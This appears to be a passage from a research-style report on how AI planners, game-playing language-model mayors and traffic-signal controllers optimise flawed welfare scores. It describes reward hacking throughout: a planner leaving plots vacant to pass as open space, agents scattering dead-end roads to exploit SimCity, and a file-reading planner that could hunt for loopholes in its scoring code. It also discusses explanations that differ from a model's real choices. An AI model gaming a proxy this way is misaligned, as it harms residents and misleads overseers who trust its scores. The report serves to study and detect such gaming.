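In a second stage, the planner turns plot boundaries into roads, one per step, until it has built a set number. Each stage takes around 100 steps, and the reward comes only at the end. Training takes about two days and more than a million practice plans.

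People decide how many facilities there will be, and the planner chooses only their locations. In one Beijing community, going from two to four of each type of facility increased the share of residential blocks with a given service nearby from about 30% to 55%. The score leaves out building costs, so little in it would stop a planner that could choose the numbers from adding facilities until it ran out of land.

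### The three scores

The service score covers education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment. The ecology score covers parks and open space:

service = average over residential zones of (services within 500 m / 5)

ecology = residential area within 300 m of a park or open space / total residential area

The reward for the first stage is α × service + ecology, where α sets the relative weight of services. The second stage has its own reward, which depends on the shape of the road network:

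traffic = (density + connectivity + spacing) / 3

density = length of roads / area of land

connectivity = 1 / (number of separate networks) + 1 / (1 + dead ends)

spacing = 1 / (1 + segments over 600 m) + 1 / (1 + segments under 100 m)

The printed formula lets connectivity reach 2, but the reported values stop at 1, so the program presumably rescales it. No cars drive on these roads, so the traffic score can't measure congestion. The score also penalizes the first dead end far more than later ones. Going from none to one lowers that term from 1 to 0.5, while going from nine to ten lowers it by less than 0.01. A planner whose network already has many dead ends would therefore have almost no reason to avoid another. The published road plans have no dead ends, so this weakness did no visible damage here.

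### Comparison with human planners

Zheng and colleagues tested the planner on two real communities in Beijing, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, each about 4 square kilometres. They kept the roads and most of the homes and treated nearly all other land as vacant. Eight professional planners, with 3 to 13 years of experience, did the same task with the same requirements. The supplement to *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* lists their scores:

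| | Human average | Best human score | AI planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huilongguan, service | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Huilongguan, ecology | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Dahongmen, service | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Dahongmen, ecology | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The AI planner tied with the best human on service in Huilongguan and beat all eight humans on the other measures. The main article reports a 15% lead over the average human on service in Dahongmen, but the individual scores give 20%. The AI planner also outscored a genetic algorithm, an older search method that combines good plans to produce better ones, by 16% to 83%.

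These gains show that the planner is good at maximizing the formulas. It had practised on them more than a million times, while the humans relied on experience and intuition. A blind test is a more independent check. One hundred designers with postgraduate-level training, but no residents, compared ten pairs of plans, one by a human and one by the AI, both based on a rough concept drawn by people. In most pairs the designers had no clear preference, although the AI plans usually had much higher ecology scores. In a few pairs they strongly preferred the AI plan. So the AI's plans look professional, but designers didn't reliably prefer the plan with the higher score.

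### Plans that score well for the wrong reasons

The study has no separate target measure, so it can't show gaming the way the highway merge experiment did, but the published plans contain two oddities.

One well-scoring plan put schools beside hospitals and clinics, which Zheng and colleagues consider bad for pupils' health. They then added a rule that blocked such sites and trained the planner further. The service score stayed the same and the ecology score rose by 5%. The planner had therefore gained nothing from the bad sites, which the score didn't distinguish from good ones.

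The other oddity is closer to gaming the score. When ecology had a relatively high weight, the planner learned to leave scattered plots vacant, which the program then relabelled as open space and counted as much as parks. The score would be the same whether the city planted trees there, which would benefit residents, or fenced the land off. Any harm to residents is an inference from the planner's documented behaviour.

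Other weaknesses follow from the formulas, but nobody has reported a planner exploiting them:

- **Size.** A school counts equally whether 500 or 5,000 children live nearby. Minimum plot sizes, such as 10,000 square metres for a school in one set of requirements, rule out tiny facilities but not overcrowded ones. A clinic on a fifth of that area earns the same credit for medical care as a hospital.
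- **Distance.** The program measures in a straight line, so a clinic across a railway counts as near even if the walk takes half an hour.
- **Cut-offs.** Moving a school from 2 kilometres away to 600 metres away earns nothing, and neither does moving it from 490 metres to 100.
- **Displacement.** Better services can raise rents and drive out poorer tenants. Equilibrium models of housing can include this effect, but here nobody pays rent or moves.

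Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real planning has to consider land ownership, rights of way, segregation and gentrification.

The service score also gives every residential zone the same weight, however many people live there. Suppose four zones of houses, A to D, have 300 residents each, and zone E, a group of cheap apartment towers, has 2,000. A planner moves a school and a clinic from a site near E to one near the houses:

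| | Services near A–D | Services near E | Service score | Average per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| After | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The score rises by more than a third, although most residents have lost two services. Weighting zones by population would fix this case. But if only 500 people lived in the towers, the population-weighted score would also rise, from 0.72 to 0.88, and the tower residents would be just as badly off. As with other ways of adding up welfare, a tester needs separate figures for each group. The ecology score has a similar bias because it counts residential land, which gives a spacious villa more weight than a crowded apartment.

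### Giving residents a vote

*AI Agent as Urban Planner* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2023) tries to build residents' interests into the planner itself. It simulates Kendall Square, a district near the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with agents that represent urban planners, developers, and low-, middle- and high-income residents. The agents vote on a new use for each parcel. Each agent's reward combines its group's preferences with conditions in the surrounding area, the density and variety of land uses in the district, and how fairly the decisions treat different groups.

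The researchers wrote the preferences by hand, on a scale from 0 (no benefit) to 1:

| Residents | Homes | Offices | Green space | Shops | Facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Middle income | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High income | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In this published table, people with low incomes gain nothing from new housing. That is a strange assumption, since they are the most likely to struggle with rent. The effect of this zero on the plans is uncertain because other parts of the reward may offset it. Qian and colleagues report greater satisfaction across income groups, but any measure of satisfaction based on these preferences would share their faults.

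This study also treats 1,250 metres as a 15-minute walk, two and a half times the distance in the Beijing study. A facility could therefore serve an area about six times as large, which makes a "15-minute city" far easier to achieve. The two studies' scores have the same name but aren't comparable.

### Intelli-Planner

Yong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Intelli-Planner*, combine reinforcement learning with a language model, GPT-3.5. The planner keeps the existing homes and chooses a use for each remaining parcel in parts of Beijing, Chicago and Madrid, with 34 to 57 parcels to fill. The language model sets targets for each land use, recommends uses for each parcel and rates the finished plan. The total score adds up five parts with equal weights:

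- *Service* is close to the earlier service score, again with a limit of 500 metres.
- *Ecology* compares the share of land used for parks and open space with a target.
- *Economy* does the same for shops, offices and recreation near homes.
- *Equity* is higher when homes are at similar distances from schools and hospitals.
- *Satisfaction* is the average rating from simulated stakeholders.

This ecology score depends on area, not location, so one large park in a far corner could meet the target. The ecology score in the 2023 study had the opposite fault, because a small open space could earn full credit for all the homes around it.

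The equity formula can reward making everyone worse off. For schools, the score is e^(−gap/800), where the gap is the difference in metres between the longest and shortest distance from a residential zone to its nearest school. Suppose there are two zones, 100 and 900 metres from a school. The gap is 800 and the score is 0.37. If the planner moves the school so that the distances are 900 and 1,000 metres, both zones are further from it, but the gap falls to 100 and the score rises to 0.88. The service score falls by 0.1, but the equity score, which averages schools and hospitals, rises by 0.26, so the total goes up. This is an inference from the formula, and the study doesn't report such a case.

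The published results do show that the total can hide a poor outcome on one part. These are the scores for Beijing:

| Plan | Service | Ecology | Economy | Equity | Satisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing neighbourhood | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2.51 |
| Random land uses | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 2.59 |
| Language model alone | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 3.30 |
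| Intelli-Planner | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 3.63 |

In the winning plan, the average residential zone has about half of the services within reach, compared with 84% in the plan made by a language model alone. The winning plan scores higher mainly because it has more green space, and many residents might prefer the plan with more services within reach.

Random land uses also outscored the existing neighbourhood in all three cities. The more likely explanation seems to be that the score leaves out much of what makes a neighbourhood work, since real shops and schools depend on customers, pupils and budgets. Yong and colleagues suggest instead that plans from decades ago may not suit current goals. Scoring a few random plans is an easy test that would be worth running on any welfare proxy for land use.

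### CityPlanner

*CityPlanner* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes building cost in the score. Its planner is a language model that works with files. It reads data about a district, writes a plan, runs a scoring program and revises the plan. The benchmark covers 1,890 urban tiles in China, each roughly 3 kilometres across. Each tile has three tasks (allocating land, building roads and placing charging stations), which makes 5,670 planning problems. The researchers set aside a fifth of the tiles for testing.

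For land allocation, the score is:

0.6 × required land uses met + 0.3 × demand served − 0.2 × cost − penalties

Meeting another 10% of the requirements therefore raises the score as much as serving another 20% of demand. A planner that maximizes the score could fill its quota of schools and parks with cheap parcels in poor locations. Nobody has reported a planner doing this, but the data would make it hard to see who lost out, because they include no demographic profiles or land ownership records.

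CityPlanner had the best average score in eight of nine combinations of task and size, but its lead on land allocation was tiny. On medium-sized problems it scored 0.459 and a conventional search method scored 0.456, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Planners trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, including one with a graph neural network, scored below 0.3, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to limited training data. The 2023 planner had a much easier task because it could train on the same community it would later plan.

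CityPlanner can also read the code that scores its plans, so it could look for loopholes. The folder with the scoring program is read-only, which should prevent CityPlanner from changing the code but not from exploiting an error in it. The study reports no such exploit, but one would be hard to notice because the same program scores the final plans.

### Offices around a metro station

*Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the areas around two metro stations in Shanghai. Its planner chooses a *floor area ratio* for each parcel as well as a land use. A ratio of 2 on a plot of 1,000 square metres means 2,000 square metres of floor space. The score weights density near the station at 0.5, predicted metro use at 0.25, limiting demolition and construction at 0.2, and variety at 0.05. Within density, offices count about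 three times as much as homes because the researchers wanted to attract jobs.

At Xintiandi, a central station, the planner scored 1.04, while the best alternative method scored 0.58. Nearly all of the difference came from offices, which supplied 98% of the planner's density score and about 80% of its total. Most of the land beside the station is currently residential, but the new plan puts offices and shops there and homes around the edge. This layout is an observed result of maximizing the score, but the harm to current residents is an inference, because the simulation does not model tenants having to find new homes. The cost term counts floor space, so demolishing cheap apartments adds as much to it as demolishing an empty warehouse of equal size.

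The researchers also tried giving homes eight times the weight of offices. The plan then had more housing and much less office space, but offices still contributed about twice as much to the score (0.038 versus 0.018). The two quantities evidently have different scales, so the weights are a poor guide to what the planner will favour. A designer can catch such misweighting by checking how many points each part contributes to a finished plan's score.

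When Yang and colleagues raised the weight on limiting demolition and construction from 0.2 to 0.8, they found that the plan preserved more of the existing area. But the reported demolition ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.47, so that ratio may be mislabelled.

They also consulted 19 people with backgrounds in transport and land-use planning, some of them students. This panel gave density a weight of only 0.23 at Xintiandi and put more emphasis on variety and on limiting reconstruction. Most members liked the density of the resulting plan. Some raised problems that the score would not have revealed, complaining that the plan ignored the area's historic character or that clusters of tall offices could make the streets hotter and less shaded.

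### Language models as judges of satisfaction

Consulting people is slow, so some researchers want to simulate them with language models. *Urban planning in the era of large language models* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes evaluating a plan by having language-model agents simulate residents' daily activities. Intelli-Planner uses a simpler method, in which GPT-3.5 plays a resident, a developer and a government department, and each rates the plan from "poor" to "very good" and gives reasons.

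The simulated resident is prompted to rate whether the *proportions* of different land uses meet daily needs and allow a comfortable life. If the planner moved every school to an inconvenient end of the neighbourhood, the proportions wouldn't change, and the rating might not either. The prompt also doesn't cover rent, noise or having to move.

To check the ratings, Yong and colleagues asked planning professors and ordinary residents whether they endorsed the model's reasons in 50 samples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

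kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts agreed with the model in 84% of cases (kappa 0.80), and the residents agreed with it in 86% (kappa 0.82). These figures are high, but endorsing a reason is different from being satisfied with a neighbourhood. Someone can agree that "15% parkland is good for families" and still hate a plan that puts the park where their home is. Reading a plausible explanation first may also make people more likely to agree. A stronger test would have residents rate the plans on a map before seeing the model's answers.

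Yong and colleagues also found that the model's ratings varied less when it chose from a few levels than when it gave a number on a continuous scale, though consistent ratings can still be wrong.

The same model also sets the targets, recommends the land uses and scores the result. Intelli-Planner's satisfaction scores were 0.07 to 0.09 higher than those of a planner trained without the recommendations, but some of this gain may come from GPT-3.5 scoring its own recommendations too highly. Satisfaction is also part of the training reward, so it can't serve as an independent target measure. Using a different language model to score the plans would reduce the self-scoring problem, but the two models may share the same biases. Real residents would still have to rate at least some of the plans.

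### Zoning rules proper

These planners all place a school or an office tower directly, as if the city owned all the land and could pay for everything. Strictly speaking, this isn't zoning, because a zoning rule limits what owners may build and leaves them to decide whether to build.

The Shanghai planner comes closest to writing zoning rules, because it chooses the density of each parcel. But it can't *upzone*, which means raising the legal density limits, such as a floor area ratio of 2.5 for homes and 4 for offices. None of the planners sets a quota for affordable housing either. On this evidence, there is little work on AI planners that write zoning rules.

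A planner rewarded for affordable homes would need a simulator in which developers can refuse to build. Suppose a developer plans a block of 100 apartments, and the city requires 20 of them to be affordable. The planner could raise the quota to 60. If the simulator automatically builds every permitted project, the score triples. In a real city, the developer might abandon the project, and no homes would be built.

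## City-building games: population and score as goals

In a city-building game, the player zones parts of a map as residential, commercial or industrial, and the program calculates from demand, pollution and other conditions whether buildings go up there. The best-known example is SimCity, which Will Wright created and Maxis released in 1989. In 2008 its source code became free to use and modify under the name Micropolis.

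Micropolis is a clear case for studying welfare proxies because anyone can read the formulas for its two main measures of success, a score from 0 to 1,000 and a population figure. Nobody planted flaws in them to test an AI planner.

### Inside the simulation

The map in SimCity has 120 by 100 tiles. *SimCity reverse diagrams* (Gingold, 2016) shows that the program runs a cycle of 16 steps 48 times per simulated year. Eight of the steps go through the tiles strip by strip, letting zones grow or decay and fires spread. Other steps recalculate power, pollution, land value, population density and crime. Crime depends on population density, police coverage and land value.

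Traffic is modeled much more crudely than in a microscopic simulator. Each trip starts on a road near a zone, turns at random at every fork, and ends after at most 30 steps. If it passes a suitable destination, the program adds traffic to the roads along the way. Trips can also use rail tiles, but these never gain traffic.

### The score

Hallucinating Splines' *Citizen Inquiries*, a guide for a website where AI agents play Micropolis, gives the score before penalties and smoothing as:

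score = (250 − min(sum of seven problems / 3, 250)) × 4

A city might have these problems:

| Problem | How the program calculates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | citywide average | 50 |
| Pollution | citywide average | 60 |
| Housing cost | average land value × 0.7 | 70 |
| Taxes | tax rate in per cent × 10 | 70 |
| Traffic | average on developed tiles × 2.4 | 80 |
| Unemployment | residents compared with jobs | 40 |
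| Fire | fires now burning × 5 | 0 |

The problems add up to 370, so the score is about 507. If average land value then falls from 100 to 50, the housing problem falls from 70 to 35 and the score rises to about 553, though nothing else has improved. Cheaper land can help tenants, but land in Micropolis also loses value when a mayor bulldozes trees and parks, and the formula still treats the drop as cheaper housing.

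The example holds only if the other six problems stay the same. According to the game's manual, *Inside The Simulator*, low land value increases crime, and a rise in crime from 50 to 85 would cancel the gain.

The program next applies percentage penalties, such as those for unpowered zones or underfunded police. It then averages the result with the previous score, starting from 500. A new city with a result of 900 at every yearly evaluation would score 700 after the first, 800 after the second and 850 after the third. A test lasting only a few simulated years would therefore understate the differences between planners.

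The game also reports an approval rating, but this can't serve as a separate target measure because it is just the score with random noise added. The program gives each of 100 simulated voters a random expectation between 0 and 999 and counts a yes vote if the score is higher.

### The population figure

population = (residential + 8 × (commercial + industrial)) × 20

One unit of industry counts as much towards "population" as eight units of residents. This ratio may be a conversion between units of different sizes, since the game's unemployment formula also matches eight units of residents to each unit of jobs. But the total still isn't a headcount, because new industry raises it even when no residents arrive. A city with 400 units of residents and 50 of jobs has a population of 16,000, and adding 10 units of industry raises that to 17,600.

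### What happens when someone optimizes them

Quast, in *a perfect simcity*, read the source code and used algorithms to design five cities for a high score and five for a high population:

| | High-score cities | High-population cities |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 937–950 | 459–525 |
| Population figure | 12,400–18,400 | 670,950–709,405 |
| Crime | 13–22 | 116–219 |
| Pollution | 30–41 | 168–179 |

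Population is a total, while most parts of the score are averages, so one can rise while the other falls, just as adding residents with below-average incomes raises a city's total income but lowers its mean. The high-population cities are crowded, dirty and dangerous. The high-score cities are cleaner and safer, but part of their score comes from weaknesses in the formula.

The largest weakness is in the unemployment problem:

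unemployment = (residential / (8 × jobs) − 1) × 255

The unemployment value has no lower limit in the version that Quast used, so a labour shortage counts as negative unemployment and offsets crime or pollution. In the high-score cities, this adds about 128 points. The formulas imply that the top city has enough residents to fill less than two thirds of its jobs, and that jobs make up about 60% of its "population" of 16,560. Hallucinating Splines gives a range of 0 to 255 for every problem, so a tester should check the code of the version in use.

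None of the high-score cities has a fire department, and four of the five have no police station. The score penalizes a city for underfunding a department but not for lacking one. It also doesn't include fire risk, only fires that are already burning. The money saved allows a tax rate of 1%, which raises the score further.

Fountains lower the average crime figure without making anyone safer. The program averages crime over two-by-two-tile squares that contain something built. About one in five new parks is a fountain, which counts as built although nobody lives there. If 100 squares have an average crime level of 40, adding 50 fountain squares with no crime lowers the average to about 27. Quast found that fountains cut the crime problem by 33 points.

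The high-score cities have average land values of 122 to 128, so lowering land value, as in the earlier example, is not a winning strategy. The likely reason is that raising land value reduces crime, according to Quast's explanation of the engine.

The simulated world also has a bug. The program stores the land value that trees, water and parks add to an area in a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255. If an area has too much greenery, the value can wrap round to a small number. A planner could then learn that large parks lower land value, a lesson that would be useless in a real city.

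Quast was looking for the best score, so these cities show how far someone can exploit the formulas, but not how often an AI planner would do so. They also show how much the best plan depends on the theory built into a simulator. Jay Forrester's *Urban Dynamics*, a 1969 model of cities often cited as an influence on SimCity, also favoured reducing the housing supply. In *The Sumerian Game*, a 1960s forerunner, the best strategy Quast found was to starve 3% of the population.

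### Planners trained on population

In *Using Fractal Neural Networks to Play SimCity 1*, Earle (2020) trained AI planners by reinforcement learning to increase a city's population, mostly on a patch of 16 by 16 tiles. At each step the planner placed one structure and the game ran for 100 ticks. The reward was the city's population plus a bonus based on how many types of zone were occupied. The planners had practically unlimited money and couldn't change taxes, so they never had to weigh a building's benefits against its cost.

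Early in training, the agents tended to place one nuclear power plant in a field of thinly populated residential zones. Later they packed the map with zones, built little industry and scattered short dead-end roads among the buildings. These roads carried hardly any traffic and so produced little pollution, but the zones beside them still grew dense.

Earle describes this as exploiting the traffic simulation. According to the game's manual, residents move out if their trips keep failing. But Quast explains that in the code, a residential zone only needs a road or rail tile beside it, which doesn't have to lead anywhere. In a real city, people in a tower block on a disconnected piece of road couldn't get to work.

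This failure was incidental to the experiment, which tested whether planners trained on small maps could work on larger ones. It comes mainly from the simulation, since such roads would not produce the same dense population in a real city. Earle had no separate measure of the target, so any harm to residents has to be inferred from the layout.

The planners failed differently on the larger maps. They couldn't keep demand for homes, shops and industry in balance, and the population swung violently. One city alternated between crowded and abandoned. Because each collapse also lowered the planner's reward, the failure was due to incompetence.

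### Magnasanti

Vincent Ocasla, an architecture student in the Philippines, had already taken the pursuit of population much further in SimCity 3000, a later game in the series. He began planning his city, Magnasanti, in 2006 and finished it in 2009. The Outline's *You can't beat an unwinnable game, but you can break it* gives its population as 6,005,407. BeyondSims' *Viceland* (2010) describes six million as the most that the game's original limits allow.

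The city had no traffic congestion, crime or abandoned buildings. But in Vice's *The Totalitarian Buddhist Who Beat Sim City*, Ocasla described suffocating air pollution, high unemployment and a police state. The city had no schools, hospitals or fire stations. Residents didn't need to leave their block, because their jobs were within walking distance and everywhere else looked the same. The interviewer noticed from the game's graphs that nobody seemed to live past 50, while The Outline gives the limit as 55.

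Ocasla knowingly passed up health ordinances that could have lengthened these lives, telling Vice that health was "not a priority, relative to the main objective". He meant the city as a criticism of rulers and planners who think that way, and he compared it to a company that pursues only profit. An AI planner could build a similar city without intending to sacrifice residents' health, because a planner rewarded only for population has no reason to build a hospital unless it attracts or keeps residents.

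### Language models as mayors

In 2026 the developer Andrew Dunn launched Hallucinating Splines, where AI agents, mostly language models, act as mayors of Micropolis cities. An agent receives the map, budget, population and demand as data, sends commands such as zoning a block or setting the tax rate, and then advances the clock.

Hallucinating Splines' *AI Mayors Take Office* lists 1,468 cities and 357 mayors, but the site can't show whether its mayors game the score or the population figure. Users choose the models and write the prompts, and visitors may not know which model or prompt a mayor used. Some mayors, such as the one whose city spells out "HI", may never have aimed for a high score or a large population.

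In *Show HN*, his announcement on the forum Hacker News, Dunn explains that one mayor is a script he wrote rather than a language model. The script has 26 settings for things like zone ratios and taxes. It changes them at random and keeps a change if the finished city beats its best result. By the time of the announcement, it had built about 250 cities, enough to distort any average over the whole site.

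Dunn also had Claude write the agents' instructions from old game guides, and wonders whether this has biased the agents towards similar designs. He compared Claude Opus 4.6 with a Codex model from OpenAI, and Opus won, but he says his prompts for the two weren't very scientific. This makes the site a poor basis for conclusions about particular models, though it is a good source of ideas for experiments.

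### Incompetence or gaming?

Bankruptcy is probably a sign that an AI mayor is incompetent, not that it is gaming its score. Gaming raises the score at the residents' expense, but persistent bankruptcy reduces both score and population, according to Hallucinating Splines, so a mayor with either goal has reason to avoid it. In *Show HN*, Dunn writes that language models scatter buildings at random and struggle to connect roads and power lines. These mistakes also hurt both the residents and the score.

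An AI mayor may leave out a fire station because the score doesn't reward it or because it forgot. Records of what the agent looked up and planned can help distinguish the two. In *CivBench*, Andrews and Heagerty (2026) kept such records for language-model agents in the strategy game Civilization VI. The agents were advised to check every 20 turns how close each player was to victory, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In eight of 20 defeats that they could have seen coming, they didn't check during the last 20 turns. Depending on the model, they carried out only 48% to 66% of their stated short-term plans within ten turns.

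If an AI mayor writes "build a fire station next year" and never does, it more likely forgot than chose to game the score. A mayor that closes its fire stations after writing that they don't affect the score does appear to be gaming it.

### A controlled version

A proper experiment would start every mayor on the same maps, name the models and publish the prompts. This is feasible. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) ran 15 of the game's built-in cities from one random seed with no mayor, paused each at years 20 and 30, and had 24 language models forecast what would happen next. It tested forecasting rather than governing, but planners could start from the same cities, and their results could be compared with the runs without a mayor to see whether they improved on doing nothing.

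The goal also has to vary. Each model could run each city under three instructions: raise the score, raise the population, or make the residents as well off as possible. A model that can't connect a power line will fail under all three. But if a model provides fire stations when told to make residents well off and removes them when told to raise the score, lack of skill can't explain the difference.

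The tester would judge all the cities by a target measure that the mayors never see. It could combine the share of homes near a fire station with crime and pollution averaged over residents, so that empty fountain squares don't count. The number of residents should exclude jobs. The measure would still be incomplete because Micropolis doesn't track everything that matters to residents.

Language models may already know the formulas, because the code and many guides to the game are public. Some runs should use a changed formula, such as one that prevents unemployment from falling below zero. If mayors stop creating labour shortages when the reward for them disappears, they were probably responding to the formula.

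Such a study would need many runs. Andrews and Heagerty concluded that their 23 usable games were too few to rank their models. Testing five models on 15 cities with three instructions, and repeating each combination four times, would take 900 runs, fewer than the number of cities already on Dunn's site.

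## Language models as traffic controllers and transport policymakers

Controlling a traffic light is much simpler for a language model than running a Micropolis city. Every 15 or 30 seconds, the model reads a description of a junction and picks one of four signal phases. Researchers have also given language models broader tasks, such as voting on how a city should pay for its buses, answering planners' exam questions and governing a simulated town.

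### How a language model runs a signal

*LLMLight* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a language model counts of the cars queuing in each lane and of those still approaching, grouped by distance from the junction. The prompt also includes advice to give priority to long queues and less weight to distant cars. The model writes out its reasoning and chooses a signal phase, which then stays green for 30 seconds.

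In a published example, seven cars were queuing to turn left from the north and south, and five were queuing to go straight from the east and west. The model compared the queues and gave the left turn a green light. A short program that always picks the longest queue would have made the same choice. The model's main reason, that long queues matter most, was already in its instructions.

Apart from the largest ones, untrained models controlled traffic signals badly. On a network of 16 junctions in Hangzhou, average travel time was 723 seconds with a version of Llama 2, compared with 616 seconds with fixed signal timing and 319 with GPT-4. Lai and colleagues therefore trained the smaller models in two stages. The models first learned to imitate GPT-4's reasoning and choices, using only examples in which GPT-4's choice matched that of a *critic*, a separate neural network that had learned which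 phases lead to short queues. In the second stage, each model wrote four answers to every prompt and was trained to favour those the critic rated highly. Imitation cut the average travel time with Llama 2 to 312 seconds, and the critic's feedback cut it to 311, so nearly all the improvement came from imitating GPT-4.

*Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning from the start. The model first trained on 3,000 traffic situations, each with a signal phase that human experts had approved or corrected. It received a reward for choosing the same phase and for following the required format. The researchers kept this reward rule simple, partly to prevent reward hacking. The model then controlled 16 junctions in CityFlow and received rewards based on queue lengths and waiting times. Every decision in a run received an equal share of the run's total reward, so a poor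 decision in a good run received as much as a good one.

*ProcessLight* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds the best signal phase for each training situation by simulating all the available phases and comparing results such as average queue length. The model earns a reward for choosing that phase and further rewards for sound reasoning. All three systems therefore learn largely to keep queues short.

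### Comparing the results

The three studies tested their controllers on the same recorded traffic. These are the average travel times in seconds for one Hangzhou recording with 2,983 vehicles:

| Controller | 2023 study | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 616 | 498 | 565 |
| Max-pressure | 325 | 290 | 344 |
| Advanced-CoLight | 304 | 485 | 329 |
| LLMLight | 311 | 299 | 337 |
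| Traffic-R1 | not included | 278 | 335 |
| ProcessLight | not included | not included | 315 |

Advanced-CoLight is a conventional reinforcement-learning controller that shares information between neighbouring junctions. In the 2023 study it slightly outperformed the best version of LLMLight in Hangzhou and did slightly worse in Jinan.

The 2025 and 2026 studies used the same simulator and signal timing, and both trained their controllers on an artificial grid of 16 junctions before testing them in Hangzhou. Yet Advanced-CoLight's travel time was 485 seconds in the 2025 study and 329 in the 2026 one. Traffic-R1 therefore beat it by 43% in the first study, which Traffic-R1's own developers ran, but lost to it slightly in the second, by Zhao and colleagues. Whether language models appear to beat reinforcement learning evidently depends a lot on how researchers set up the competing controllers.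 The comparison with max-pressure control varied less, with Traffic-R1's travel time 4% shorter in the 2025 study and 3% shorter in the 2026 one.

ProcessLight, a model with three billion adjustable weights, had the shortest average travel time in its developers' own test. Its lead over Advanced-CoLight was small for a model of that size, at 4% on this recording and less than 1% on both a busier Hangzhou recording and one from Jinan.

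Language models may be more useful in unusual situations. Zou and colleagues added emergency vehicles to the Hangzhou traffic and found that these vehicles waited an average of 8 seconds under Traffic-R1, 22 under max-pressure control and 25 under Advanced-CoLight. But max-pressure control treats emergency vehicles like any others, so a simple rule that gives them priority would be a fairer comparison.

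Other researchers leave routine decisions to a conventional controller. In *VLMLight*, a language model hands critical cases to a slower reasoning process, which cuts emergency vehicles' waits by up to 65%. *ReasonLight* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that also receives camera images to accept or change the controller's choice, and reports cutting these waits by up to 88.7%. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) argues against giving a language model direct control, because its answers can be inconsistent and may come too slowly.

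Traffic-R1 has nonetheless controlled real signals. It runs ten junctions, which more than 55,000 drivers pass each day, in an unnamed Chinese city. In a six-week comparison with manual control, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 and the longest from 50.3 to 48.1. Staff spent about half an hour on the work instead of two hours. The Manchester studies lacked such measurements from real streets. But queue figures don't show how long pedestrians or side-street drivers waited, and a language model may not have been necessary, since max-pressure control might also have beaten the manual plans.

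### Do the written reasons explain the choices?

Language models appeal to engineers partly because they explain their decisions. Lai and colleagues showed LLMLight's reasoning in five situations to four traffic police officers, nine experienced drivers and two AI specialists, and all 15 approved of it. Their approval shows that the explanations were plausible, but the model could have chosen the signal phases for reasons other than those it gave.

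Zou and colleagues warn that when a language model explains another controller's decisions afterwards, its explanation can differ from the controller's real logic. Traffic-R1 removes one source of mismatch by choosing the signal phase itself. But its rewards depend on the format of the answer, the chosen phase and the resulting traffic, so it can still receive the full reward for a good choice that follows a false explanation.

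In *OracleTSC*, Jacob, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem that they call *reasoning drift*. When a model was uncertain, it gave widely differing explanations for the same traffic and chose different phases. Longer reasoning didn't help. They rewarded the model for settling on one answer across repeated attempts and filtered out weak rewards. Together, these changes cut travel time by 75% compared with the untrained model. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency is only a proxy for good reasoning.

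ProcessLight tests the reasoning more directly. Its model's reasoning must include claims that a program can check, such as "the east–west queue is longer than the north–south one." If any claim in a step is false, the step scores −1. Otherwise, its score is the share of important claims it contains, based on a list from a larger model.

Zhao and colleagues inserted false claims and poor final choices into the model's reasoning in 100 traffic situations. Training on the final choice alone would have pushed 22% of the reasoning steps in the wrong direction, for example by reinforcing a false claim because the chosen signal phase happened to be right. Checking each step caught all the inserted errors. This suggests that choosing the right phase is a flawed proxy for sound reasoning, although the researchers constructed the failure themselves.

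True claims can still be irrelevant to the decision, so the researchers also delete one reasoning step at a time and measure how much the probabilities of the four phases change. The steps about the factor that mattered most in a given situation, such as congestion on the road ahead, tended to have the largest effect. This is better evidence that the reasons influence the choice than a panel's approval is. But the scores used in training are calculated before reinforcement learning begins, so they wouldn't change if the model's reasons later stopped influencing its choices.

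### A simulated referendum

In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) asked language models how a city should fund its public transport. This question is more political than signal control, which works within rules that people have already agreed on. The "alignment problem" in the title is the gap between the policies that planners derive from mathematical models and those that the public will accept.

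Each policy combined three choices, which made 27 policies in all:

- a fare of $0.75, $1.25 or $1.75 per trip
- a sales tax of 0.5%, 1% or 1.5%
- a fee for drivers of $0, $0.50 or $1 per trip

Yan and colleagues first evaluated the policies with a conventional model of a city whose residents have different incomes and choose between bus and car. Fares, taxes and fees pay for better bus services, so some people switch from car to bus and traffic moves faster. For each policy, the model calculates travel times, the total utility of all travellers and the utility of the worst-off traveller.

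The researchers then had GPT-4o represent each of Chicago's 77 community areas. They gave it the community's name and the travel times and costs under every policy, but not the utility figures, and asked it to consider residents' disposable income, other spending and access to destinations. Each simulated representative ranked five policies. If no policy had a majority of first choices, the researchers eliminated the one with the fewest and transferred its votes to the next choice on those ballots, repeating this until one policy had a majority. They held ten rounds, repeated the exercise with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and also ran GPT-4o on 88 neighbourhoods in Houston.

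| | Sales tax | Fare | Driver fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago: current policy | 1% | $1.25 | $0 |
| Chicago: highest total utility | 1.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Chicago: best for the worst-off | 1.5% | $0.75 | $1 |
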